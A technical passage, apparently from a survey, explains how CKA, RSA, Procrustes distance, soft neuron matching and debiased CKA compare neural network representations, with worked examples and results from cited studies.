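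Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, show cases where the bandwidth σ does matter. They compared points on two curved shapes, a spiral called the Swiss roll and an S-curve, which can be bent into each other without tearing. CKA was low with σ at the median distance. A smaller σ gave a high score, because points that are neighbours on one shape are neighbours on the other. They also merged five concentric rings one by one and compared each stage with the original. CKA tracked the merging with a smaller bandwidth but not with the median one. Someone who uses RBF CKA therefore has to decide whether local or overall arrangement matters for their question.

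### When RSA and CKA coincide

RSA compares distances and CKA compares dot products, but squared distances follow directly from dot products:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, uses this relation to prove that the two methods give identical scores if RSA centers its tables and compares them by cosine. Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i and Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so centering removes both and leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor −2 appears in both networks' tables and cancels in the cosine.

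The example confirms this. The first row of squared distances in X is 0, 4, 16, 20. Every row and column has a mean of 10, so centering gives −10, −6, 6, 10, which is −2 times the first row of XXᵀ (5, 3, −3, −5).

The proof also covers nonlinear kernels. With the RBF kernel, Dᵢⱼ becomes 2 − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ), which grows with distance but levels off at 2. RBF CKA is therefore a centered form of topological RSA, a recent variant that reduces the differences between large distances to emphasize which inputs are close.

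Williams points to essentially the same result in earlier mathematical work on other problems. Diedrichsen and colleagues had also arrived at linear CKA, by correcting the cosine between distance tables for correlated errors. The errors are correlated because two distances that involve the same input share that input's noise. The correction gives linear CKA provided that the distances are the ordinary noisy ones and the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still puts the two methods in different families, with CKA as its example of a spectral measure and RSA as its example of a geometric one.

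As most researchers use them, RSA and CKA give different numbers, because standard RSA doesn't center and often uses rank correlations, which Williams's proof does not cover.

| Layer compared with X | RSA, Spearman | RSA, cosine without centering | RSA, cosine with centering (linear CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (rotated) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E (first neuron halved) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| T (second neuron deleted) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
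| G (shares the stronger distinction) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| H (shares the weaker distinction) | −0.87 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The uncentered cosine is high throughout because distances are never negative, so any two tables of distances point in roughly the same direction. In the three-input example, the squared distances are 1, 4, 1 in one network and 9, 0, 9 in the other. Their cosine is 1/3, although linear CKA is 0. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentered score below 1/3. He considers this inflation an argument for centering but leaves open whether RSA should always include it.

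*From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses the same two properties, centering and invariance to scale, to derive another equivalent form of CKA. It scales down a centered similarity matrix until the entries are tiny, then adds 1/n to each. Every row then sums to 1, so the matrix can serve as the transition probabilities of a random walk over the inputs. CKA between two such random walks equals the original CKA, because centering removes the added constant and scaling doesn't change the cosine.

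### The argument from training

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be invariant to rotation but not to stretching, because of how gradient descent works. The linear case shows why the similarity matrix matters. Suppose a linear readout f = Xw, with weights w, is trained by gradient descent to predict targets y from X, using squared error and step size η.

1. One step of gradient descent changes w by −ηXᵀ(f − y).
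2. It therefore changes the predictions by −ηXXᵀ(f − y).

The activations enter the second line only through XXᵀ, so two layers with the same similarity matrix produce the same predictions at every step, as long as both readouts start from zero. Rotating X therefore has no effect on learning, but stretching it changes how fast the readout reduces errors. A readout on X reduces errors along X's stronger distinction four times as fast as errors along its weaker one, while a readout on E reduces both at the same speed.

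For nonlinear networks, the argument holds for plain gradient descent if the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Adam, a widely used alternative, adjusts the step for each weight separately, so a rotation can change the course of training.

In a ReLU layer, X can become E without changing any output of the network, but linear CKA falls from 1 to 0.857. Shrinking the first neuron further, with matching increases in its outgoing weights, lowers the score towards 0.24, and the outputs still don't change. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that scaling and duplicating neurons changes the weights of the directions in the centered similarity matrix, and that the network's function does not determine these weights. It proposes removing these freedoms before computing CKA.

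The training argument still holds here, since X and E would respond differently to further training and their CKA score reflects that. But it does not establish that CKA ignores the right things. A score below 1 is not evidence that two trained networks compute different functions, and a score of 1 does not show that they compute the same one, because a rotated copy of a ReLU layer's representation scores 1 but would generally give different outputs.

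In practice, networks trained in similar ways may not differ much by pure rescaling, since their directions of large variance tend to agree. Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, which directly affects the scale of activations. The representations were still similar as measured by CKA, and differed most in the last convolutional layer.

### The layer-matching test

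CKA became a standard tool through an experiment by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. For every layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

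| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
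| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |

Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the division by ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖. Without this normalization, a layer with large activations scores highly against almost any layer, and the success rate drops from 99.3% to 22.2%. The mean CCA correlation did worse than guessing, so something other than depth must have determined which layer scored highest, probably width. The first layers of these networks have 16,384 neurons, and there are only 50,000 training images, so CCA can easily fit chance patterns.

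The results for transformers support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models with 12 sublayers each, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. They took the activations at four points within each sublayer. The 75,804 tokens gave far more rows than neurons, and every measure did much better than chance. Squared CCA found the right sublayer between 87.8% and 95.3% of the time, depending on the point. Linear CKA ranged from 73.6% to 95.6% and did worse than squared CCA at three of the four points. RBF CKA, with σ at 0.4 times the median distance, ranged from 89.1% to 98.1%.

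The large gap on convolutional networks is thus strong evidence against using CCA with too few inputs for the width of the layers, but weaker evidence that variance weighting is better in general. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is plausible for networks that differ only in their random initialization. It gives little help in interpreting a particular score, such as 0.8.

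### Depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues then used linear CKA to study how networks change with their design. They repeated the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 95.0%, but the network with eight times the depth reached only 91.9%. In that network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they did little. Simple classifiers trained on each layer supported this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The classifier evidence matters because later work found that a few dominant inputs can produce large blocks of similar layers in CKA plots.

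Wider networks developed more similar representations. As the number of channels per layer rose from 4 to 4,096, CKA between networks with different random initializations approached 1, levelling off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. The similarity was concentrated in the directions with the most variance. In the layer just before the output, two networks shared only about ten such directions, which is the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

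Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, also had similar early layers but different later ones. These early layers were much less similar to those of untrained networks, so the shared architecture alone does not explain the agreement.

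## Distances after the best rotation or neuron matching

CKA scores T, which has lost one of the two distinctions in X, higher than E, which keeps both. Procrustes distance ignores the same transformations as linear CKA but ranks E and T in the opposite order. It rotates one activation matrix to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap. Peter Schönemann solved the problem of finding the best rotation, known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, in 1966.

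### Orthogonal Procrustes, step by step

The method starts from two centered matrices with equally many columns. If one layer is narrower, columns of zeros can fill the gap.

1. Divide each matrix by its norm, so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. This removes isotropic scaling.
2. Expand the squared distance between X and a rotated Y: ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2 tr(XᵀYQ). The trace is the cosine of the angle between X and YQ, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. The best Q is the one that makes this cosine largest.
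3. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal.
4. Move U to the end of the product, which leaves the trace unchanged: tr(USVᵀQ) = tr(SZ), with Z = VᵀQU. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace can't exceed σ₁ + σ₂ + … It reaches this limit when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = VUᵀ.
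5. The best cosine is therefore the sum of the singular values, and the distance that remains is √(2 − 2Σσᵢ).

In the example, XᵀE has 8 and 4 on its diagonal before scaling, and the norms of X and E are √20 and √8. The cosine is (8 + 4)/√160 = 0.949.

| Layer compared with X | Singular values | Best cosine | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (rotated) | 0.800, 0.200 | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| E (first neuron halved) | 0.632, 0.316 | 0.949 | 18.4° | 0.32 |
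| T (second neuron deleted) | 0.894, 0 | 0.894 | 26.6° | 0.46 |
| G (shares the stronger distinction) | 0.632, 0 | 0.632 | 50.8° | 0.86 |
| H (shares the weaker distinction) | 0.316, 0 | 0.316 | 71.6° | 1.17 |

Published Procrustes values aren't always on the same scale. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) report the squared distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Other versions use the angle, or skip step 1 so that a difference in overall size also counts. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt call Procrustes a classical but often overlooked measure, and it did consistently well in their benchmark.

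### Why CKA and Procrustes disagree about E and T

Procrustes and CKA both depend on the singular values of XᵀY. Procrustes sums them, CKA sums their squares, and each divides its sum by a matching norm.

The effect is easy to draw for X, E and T, because their neurons separate the inputs along the same two distinctions. Each layer becomes an arrow in a plane, with one coordinate for each distinction. For Procrustes, the coordinates are the lengths of the layer's two columns, so X is (4, 2), E is (2, 2) and T is (4, 0). For CKA, they are the squared lengths, so X is (16, 4), E is (4, 4) and T is (16, 0). In both cases, the score for two layers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

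E and T are 45 degrees apart in both drawings, and X lies between them. In the Procrustes drawing, X is 18.4 degrees from E and 26.6 from T. The CKA drawing uses squared coordinates, and squaring turns X towards its stronger distinction. That is the only distinction T has, so X is now 31.0 degrees from E and 14.0 from T.

Procrustes is better than CKA at detecting the loss of a moderately weak direction, because CKA weights directions by squared variance. Procrustes is still not very sensitive to very weak directions, though. If a layer has two directions and the weaker has 1% of the variance, deleting it leaves a Procrustes cosine of 0.995 and a CKA of 0.99995.

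### The Bures distance between similarity matrices

Procrustes looks like a different kind of method from CKA because it fits a rotation, but the similarity matrices alone are enough to compute it. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, set out the connection, which Harvey and other colleagues had proved earlier. For K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, define the fidelity

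F(K, L) = tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½]

The squared singular values of XᵀY are the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX, and K^½LK^½ has the same eigenvalues apart from zeros. The trace of the square root of K^½LK^½ is therefore the sum of the singular values, so F equals the sum in step 5. The Procrustes cosine is F(K, L)/√(tr K · tr L), also called the normalized Bures similarity. The Procrustes distance is √(tr K + tr L − 2F(K, L)), which is the Bures distance that physicists use to compare quantum states.

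CKA and Procrustes can therefore both compare two similarity matrices. In the example, the eigenvalues of K, computed from X, are 16 and 4, and those of L, computed from E, are 4 and 4. Their eigenvectors coincide, so F is √(16 × 4) + √(4 × 4) = 12, the same sum as before.

### What makes a score a distance

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* treats Procrustes as one member of a family of measures. To define one, a researcher chooses how to preprocess the activations and which alignments to allow, then takes the smallest distance or angle that any allowed alignment achieves. The result is a true distance, or metric, if every allowed alignment preserves distances and the alignments form a group, so that undoing one or applying two in a row gives another allowed alignment.

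A metric is symmetric, is zero only for representations that count as equivalent, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proves the inequality as follows. Let Q₁ be the best alignment of Z onto X, and Q₂ the best alignment of Y onto Z.

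1. Q₂Q₁ is an allowed alignment of Y onto X, so d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YQ₂Q₁‖.
2. By the ordinary triangle inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖X − ZQ₁‖ + ‖ZQ₁ − YQ₂Q₁‖.
3. Since Q₁ preserves distances, the last term equals ‖Z − YQ₂‖, and the sum is d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

Step 3 fails if the alignments are allowed to stretch the representations. A measure that ignores stretching can still be a metric if it first whitens both layers and then allows only rotations. CCA does this, so it belongs to the family, and the arccosine of its mean correlation is a metric.

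CKA is a similarity, and the obvious way to turn it into a distance, 1 − CKA, violates the triangle inequality. In the example, 1 − CKA is 0.14 between E and X and 0.03 between X and T, but 0.29 between E and T, which is more than the sum of the other two. Since CKA is the cosine of an angle between two matrices, its arccosine is a metric. The angles are 31.0 degrees between E and X and 14.0 degrees between X and T, and they add up to exactly the 45 degrees between E and T. One minus the Procrustes cosine also violates the triangle inequality, and taking the arccosine of the Procrustes cosine instead gives a metric.

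Violations of the triangle inequality also occur in real data. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* compared 48 regions of the mouse brain using recordings made during a film clip. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 violated the inequality at least once with one minus the Procrustes cosine, and 14 did with rank-correlation RSA. The same cosine-based score produced violations in 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks, compared at their first layer. Clustering the brain regions with this score and with the corresponding metric gave trees that were only about 85% similar.

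### What a distance permits

Clustering relies on the triangle inequality because two networks that are both close to a third should also be close to each other. A metric also lets researchers treat each network as a point with coordinates. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* found that about 20 coordinates per network were enough to reproduce 95% of the distances to within 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the artificial networks. Two coordinates, the usual number in published plots, distorted the distances badly. Ordinary statistical methods can use the coordinates as inputs. Regression on them predicted a network's test accuracy moderately well, even when the coordinates came from the first layer, which had the same design in every network.

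The choice of alignments matters especially for convolutional layers. Flattening such a layer into one row of neurons lets a rotation mix different positions in the image. A set of pictures then counts as identical to the same set with the pixels of every picture scrambled in the same way. The proposed alternative treats each position as a separate input, as Raghu and colleagues did, and rotates only the channels. Also allowing a shift of the whole image made little difference, because the best shifts were usually close to zero.

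A distance between representations can also be used to measure the length of a path through them. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats a network's successive layers as steps along such a path. It first whitens the activations to make layers of different shapes and types easier to compare.

He and colleagues used angular Procrustes distance to study data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, such as by adding noise or cropping. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of augmentation, then recorded their activations for 10,000 unaltered test images. Networks trained with increasingly strong noise lay in order along a path. Without the rotation step, this order disappeared, even though the networks started from the same random initialization. A linear regression on the aligned activations could also predict the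 noise strength for a network left out of the fit.

Some of the movement was no larger than chance variation. For noise confined to a patch of the image, He and colleagues found that augmentation and changing the random start had effects of similar size until the noise level reached about 0.2.

They also measured the angles between the paths for eight kinds of augmentation, which ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Pairs of augmentations with wider angles gained more accuracy when their networks voted together. He and colleagues suggest that angles below 90 degrees could indicate a real similarity between augmentations, because random directions in a space of about a million dimensions are almost perpendicular. But 90 degrees may be the wrong baseline, because three networks that differ only by chance are about equally far from one another and so form a triangle with angles of about 60 degrees.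 The link with voting accuracy is better evidence that the angles mean something.

Procrustes has a practical advantage over the arccosine of CKA here, because after the rotation researchers can compare each input's position in the two networks and see which inputs moved. When a small share of the training images was grey, He and colleagues found that the images that moved most in an early layer tended to share simple features such as bright backgrounds and diagonal edges. They found no obvious pattern among the images that moved most in the last layer before the output.

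### Matching neurons instead of rotating

In a ReLU layer, a general rotation isn't a reparameterisation, so a researcher may want to allow only reorderings. Permutation Procrustes follows the same steps, but Q must be a permutation matrix, which pairs each neuron of one layer with exactly one neuron of the other. Trying every pairing is impossible even for moderately wide layers, but finding the best one is a linear assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in time cubic in the number of neurons.

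R is no longer a perfect match for X. The dot products between their neurons are:

| | First neuron of R | Second neuron of R |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron of X | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Second neuron of X | −2.8 | 2.8 |

Pairing the neurons in their given order gives 11.3 + 2.8 = 14.1, and the other order gives 8.5. Both layers have a squared norm of 20, so the highest cosine is 14.1/20 = 0.707. E still scores 0.949, and T, with an added column of zeros, still scores 0.894.

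One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. To compare layers of different widths, one can pair each neuron in one layer with its best match in the other, even if several share the same match, but Khosla and Williams (2023) show in *Soft Matching Distance* that this is misleading. Suppose two layers have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third layer contains copies of all six neurons. Both small layers match the third perfectly, although they don't match each other at all. In general, this method makes a wide layer look similar to almost any other layer.

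Their alternative, soft matching, allows a neuron to divide its match among several partners. Each of the p neurons in X has a weight of 1/p to give away, and each of the q neurons in Y must receive a total of 1/q. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from neuron i to neuron j, the score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

In the three-layer case, each small layer now scores 0.5 against the wide one. When the widths are equal, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. A distance version replaces the correlations with squared differences. It is a form of Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement needed to carry one set of points onto another, so it obeys the triangle inequality.

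T scores 0.5 against X because its only neuron must be matched half to the first neuron of X, with a correlation of 1, and half to the second, with a correlation of 0. Duplicating a neuron also affects the score, even though it needn't change a network's function. If we add a copy of X's first neuron, the soft matching score between the enlarged network and the original X is 0.83.

### Measures fitted to ReLU layers

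Correlation ignores the scale of a neuron's activations, so the correlation version of soft matching does not change when neurons are reordered or individually rescaled by positive factors. These are the two kinds of linear map that give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU. E scores 1 and R scores 0.67, which is the correct order for a ReLU layer. The distance version does change under rescaling if it compares activations without first normalizing each neuron.

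Godfrey and colleagues designed two measures for these symmetries. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also presents the activation function's symmetries as a basis for such measures.

The first is a version of permutation Procrustes that divides each neuron's column by its length before matching. The score is 1 − δ/(2√d), where δ is the distance remaining after matching and d is the number of neurons. A score of 0 would require every matched pair of neurons to be perfectly anticorrelated. Uncorrelated pairs give 0.29, which is a more useful baseline than 0. In small convolutional networks with different random starts, the average score was 0.62 in an early layer and 0.44 in a later one, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 for the similarity score based on ordinary Procrustes.

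The second is a version of CKA that multiplies two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and keeps only the largest product, instead of adding up the products as a dot product does. Rotation changes the largest product but reordering the neurons doesn't, and dividing each column by its length removes the effect of rescaling. Layers at the same depth were still the most similar, but later layers matched less well across random starts than under ordinary CKA. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge in a correction that taking the largest product does not give a valid kernel, so the usual theory of CKA does not apply to this measure. They point to a valid kernel with the same symmetries, exp(−c‖x − y‖₁), where ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences.

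Like CCA, all these measures ignore the information that variance carries about a neuron's importance. For example, soft matching gives G and H the same score, 0.5.

### Do networks share neuron axes?

Khosla and Williams tested whether training fixes only the distances between inputs and leaves the axes to chance. They gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation and recalculated the soft matching score with a second network at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. If the axes were arbitrary, the networks would have matched no better before the rotation than after it, and there would be no point in matching individual neurons.

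The result held for networks with different random starts, for two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CKA, Procrustes and CCA could not have detected this result, because they give the same score at every step of the rotation. The axes are similar but not identical, which fits the mixture of matched and unmatched neurons that Li and colleagues found.

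A stitching experiment by Godfrey and colleagues indicates roughly how much neuron matching leaves out. They fed the activations of one small convolutional network into the later layers of another through a map that could only reorder and positively rescale channels. At all but one of the ReLU layers, the combined network came within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy of about 91%. With an unrestricted linear map, it nearly matched the originals. Linear maps of very low rank did worse than reordering and rescaling, even though they had more adjustable parameters.

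The activation function is a likely cause of the shared axes, because it acts on each neuron separately. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in image classifiers responded to a recognisable concept, then rotated the activations and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows each block's output, the count dropped. It did not drop in a version trained without that ReLU, though this version had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. In ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point, the count rose.

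Khosla and Williams also compared four image networks with human brain scans. Linear predictivity ranked all the networks similarly, and did the same for three visual pathways. Soft matching ranked convolutional networks above transformers for the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, and ranked this pathway above the other two. Neuroscientists would expect this of networks trained to recognise objects. The result is weaker evidence about single neurons, however, because each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many cells. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision models and likewise found that soft matching separated model families better than Procrustes did, and Procrustes better than linear predictivity.

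### Matching learned features

No activation function acts on the individual coordinates of a language model's residual stream, so there is less reason to match them one by one. Researchers can instead match features learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vectors from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few for each input. Each feature has an activation for every input, as a neuron does, so one-to-one or soft matching can pair the features of two models by the correlations between their activations.

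Autoencoder features avoid the problem of arbitrary coordinates, because rotating the autoencoder's weights along with the residual stream leaves every feature activation and reconstruction error unchanged. A crosscoder learns one list of features from both models, with a separate set of direction vectors for each model. A feature may be shared if its vector has a substantial length in both models, and may be specific to one model if its vector is close to zero in the other.

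Both methods compare the models through an additional trained network, which can introduce its own differences. A useful control is to train two autoencoders on the same model from different random starts and match their features. If many features still have no match, then unmatched features between two different models are weak evidence that the models differ.

### The measures side by side

All the measures in the table ignore a constant offset in each neuron. The second column gives the other transformations they ignore, and the remaining columns show the scores of the example layers against X. For regression, X is the layer to be predicted.

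| Measure | Transformations ignored | R | E | T | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear regression, R² | any invertible linear map of the predicting layer; rotation and isotropic scaling of the predicted one | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation | rotation, isotropic scaling | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |
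| Linear CKA | rotation, isotropic scaling | 1 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Procrustes, cosine | rotation, isotropic scaling | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Permutation Procrustes, cosine | reordering, isotropic scaling | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Soft matching, correlation | reordering, positive rescaling of single neurons | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReLU version of permutation Procrustes | reordering, positive rescaling of single neurons | 0.59 | 1 | needs equal widths | 0.50 | 0.50 |

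## Errors from too few inputs or neurons

An activation matrix usually covers only a few thousand of all possible inputs, and in neuroscience it also covers only some of the neurons. Linear CKA comes out too high with too few inputs and too low with too few neurons.

### The chance level of CKA

If two layers respond independently of each other, the covariances between their neurons are zero on average. But CKA squares these covariances before adding them up, so chance deviations in either direction raise the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that if the d_x neurons of X and the d_y neurons of Y are independent and all have variance 1, the squared covariances between the layers add up to d_x d_y/(n−1) on average, where n is the number of inputs.

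For two independent layers of equal width d with Gaussian activations, the chance level follows from this:

1. The covariance of two independent neurons, measured over n inputs, varies around zero with variance 1/(n−1). There are d² pairs of neurons between the layers, so the expected sum of squares is d²/(n−1).
2. Within X, the d(d−1) covariances between different neurons vary in the same way and contribute d(d−1)/(n−1).
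3. The d variances within X are each close to 1, with an expected square of 1 + 2/(n−1). Together with step 2, the sum of squares within X is d(n+d)/(n−1). Y gives the same.
4. CKA divides the sum between the layers by the geometric mean of the two sums within them, which gives approximately d/(n+d).

| Neurons in each layer | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
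| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

For unequal widths, the chance level is √(d_x d_y / ((n+d_x)(n+d_y))). At a fixed number of inputs, wider networks therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

Neurons in real layers are correlated, which lowers the chance level. The chance level depends on the effective number of dimensions, which the participation ratio measures as γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the centered similarity matrix. It equals d if d directions have equal variance and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. For X in the example, it is 20²/272 = 1.47. The average CKA over all possible shuffles of the rows of one activation matrix is exactly √(γ_X γ_Y)/(n−1), with both participation ratios computed from the data. This gives the chance level for a given comparison without assuming anything about the distribution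 of activations.

### Unbiased HSIC and debiased CKA

Nearly all of the chance score comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices. A diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is never negative. Two wide layers both have large positive diagonals, whatever they respond to, so multiplying matching diagonal entries always raises the score. When the layers are unrelated, the off-diagonal products are negative as often as positive, so they tend to cancel.

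In 2007, Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the numerator of CKA. It leaves out every term that uses the same input twice where the definition calls for two different ones. Kornblith and colleagues later built a debiased CKA on it, using an equivalent form by Székely and Rizzo:

1. Compute the similarity matrix of each layer and set its diagonal to zero.
2. Replace each off-diagonal entry aᵢⱼ with aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n−2) − rⱼ/(n−2) + t/((n−1)(n−2)), where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole matrix. Leave the diagonal at zero. (Ordinary centering would put nonzero numbers back on it.)
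3. Multiply the matching entries of the two matrices, add up the products and divide by n(n−3). This is the unbiased HSIC.
4. Divide it by the square root of the product of each layer's unbiased HSIC with itself.

The example shows the effect of the correction. E, G and H are all squares of four points and differ only in which input sits at which corner. Ignoring rotations, shuffling the rows of any one of them produces these three arrangements equally often.

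| Layer compared with X | Linear CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| G | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| H | 0.17 | −0.97 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0 |

The chance level is therefore 0.57, and G's score of 0.69 is only slightly above it. Debiased CKA moves the average to zero, so some layers must have negative scores, which ordinary CKA never produces. H scores so low because the two most similar pairs of inputs in X, 1 and 2 and also 3 and 4, are at opposite corners in H.

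Such extreme values occur because there are only four inputs. Debiased CKA is close to an ordinary correlation over the n(n−1)/2 pairs of inputs, so for unrelated layers its standard deviation is about √2/n, or 0.0014 with 1,000 inputs. A slightly negative score means no detectable similarity.

### What the correction changes in brain comparisons

Brain data usually have few inputs and many measurement channels, so the chance level is high. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) first compared matrices of random numbers in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Both matrices had 1,024 rows, but one had 1,024 columns and the other had between 10 and 250,000. By the formula for unequal widths, the chance level rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at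 zero.

Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. The recordings were functional MRI scans for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854 images. As controls, they replaced the brain data with random numbers or shuffled it so that responses no longer matched their images.

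Ordinary CKA gave high scores to the random numbers. For the scans, its score was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled order, and for MEG the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for both the random numbers and the shuffled order. With the correct order, it was slightly positive for the scans and zero for MEG. Only the debiased scores reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas match early network layers best and later areas match later layers best.

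Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general structure of brain responses, because shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. A simpler explanation is that the two controls have different effective numbers of dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, and therefore different chance levels. Shuffling preserves a recording's effective number of dimensions, whereas independent random numbers spread their variance over as many dimensions as possible. The lack of similarity in MEG is also weak evidence against a relation, because the signal is noisy and Murphy and colleagues expect that more data or different preprocessing could reveal one.

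### When only some neurons are recorded

Debiased CKA does not correct for missing neurons. This rarely matters for artificial networks, where a researcher can record a whole layer, but an electrode array reaches only a tiny fraction of a brain area.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low on average. The numerator compares neurons from different systems and stays correct. The terms in the denominator compare a system with itself, so they include each neuron's product with itself, which is always positive and makes the denominator too large. If Q_a and Q_b are the numbers of recorded neurons, and each neuron's activations have been normalised, then approximately

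average debiased CKA = true CKA / √((1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b))

where γ_a and γ_b are the participation ratios with unlimited inputs and neurons. Suppose two populations have identical representations with a participation ratio of 100. With 50 neurons recorded from each, they score 0.34 instead of 1, and with 1,000 they score 0.91. In Murphy and colleagues' random matrices, debiased CKA did not depend on the number of columns, but Chun and colleagues point out that this holds only because the true similarity was zero.

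Whether a score is too high or too low can depend on whether the measured neurons are the whole layer or a sample from a larger population. Two independent Gaussian matrices with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons have an ordinary CKA of about 0.5. If those neurons are the complete layers, 0.5 is too high, because the layers are unrelated and the score falls towards 0 as inputs are added. If they are random samples from two much larger populations with the same statistics, 0.5 is too low. All inputs are equally dissimilar in both populations, so the score rises towards 1 as neurons are added. The data are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to decide whether to compare the measured neurons or the populations.

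### How sampling distorts eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, trace the loss to individual principal components, the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. CKA weights the overlap between two layers' components by their variances, so they studied how missing neurons change these components. They modelled recording as a random projection of the full population onto fewer neurons.

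The eigenvalues change, and if there are fewer neurons than inputs, many of them become exactly zero. The eigenvectors also mix. A strong direction changes little, but a weak one spreads over many measured directions, which Kang and colleagues call delocalization. When one direction stands out from a background of equal ones, the ratio of inputs to neurons sets a sharp threshold for its strength. If its strength is below that threshold, the measured direction is almost unrelated to the true one. Mixed directions overlap less with their counterparts in the other system, so CKA falls.

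Their correction works backwards from the measured components, for the common case where one system is a fully observed artificial network:

1. Assume that the true eigenvalues follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−1−δ), and find the δ that best explains the measured ones.
2. Use random matrix theory to calculate a table Q of the expected squared overlaps between measured and true eigenvectors.
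3. The measured overlaps between the two systems are, on average, M = QM̃, where M̃ contains the true overlaps. Search for the M̃ with entries between 0 and 1 that makes QM̃ closest to M.
4. Calculate CKA from the inferred eigenvalues and overlaps.

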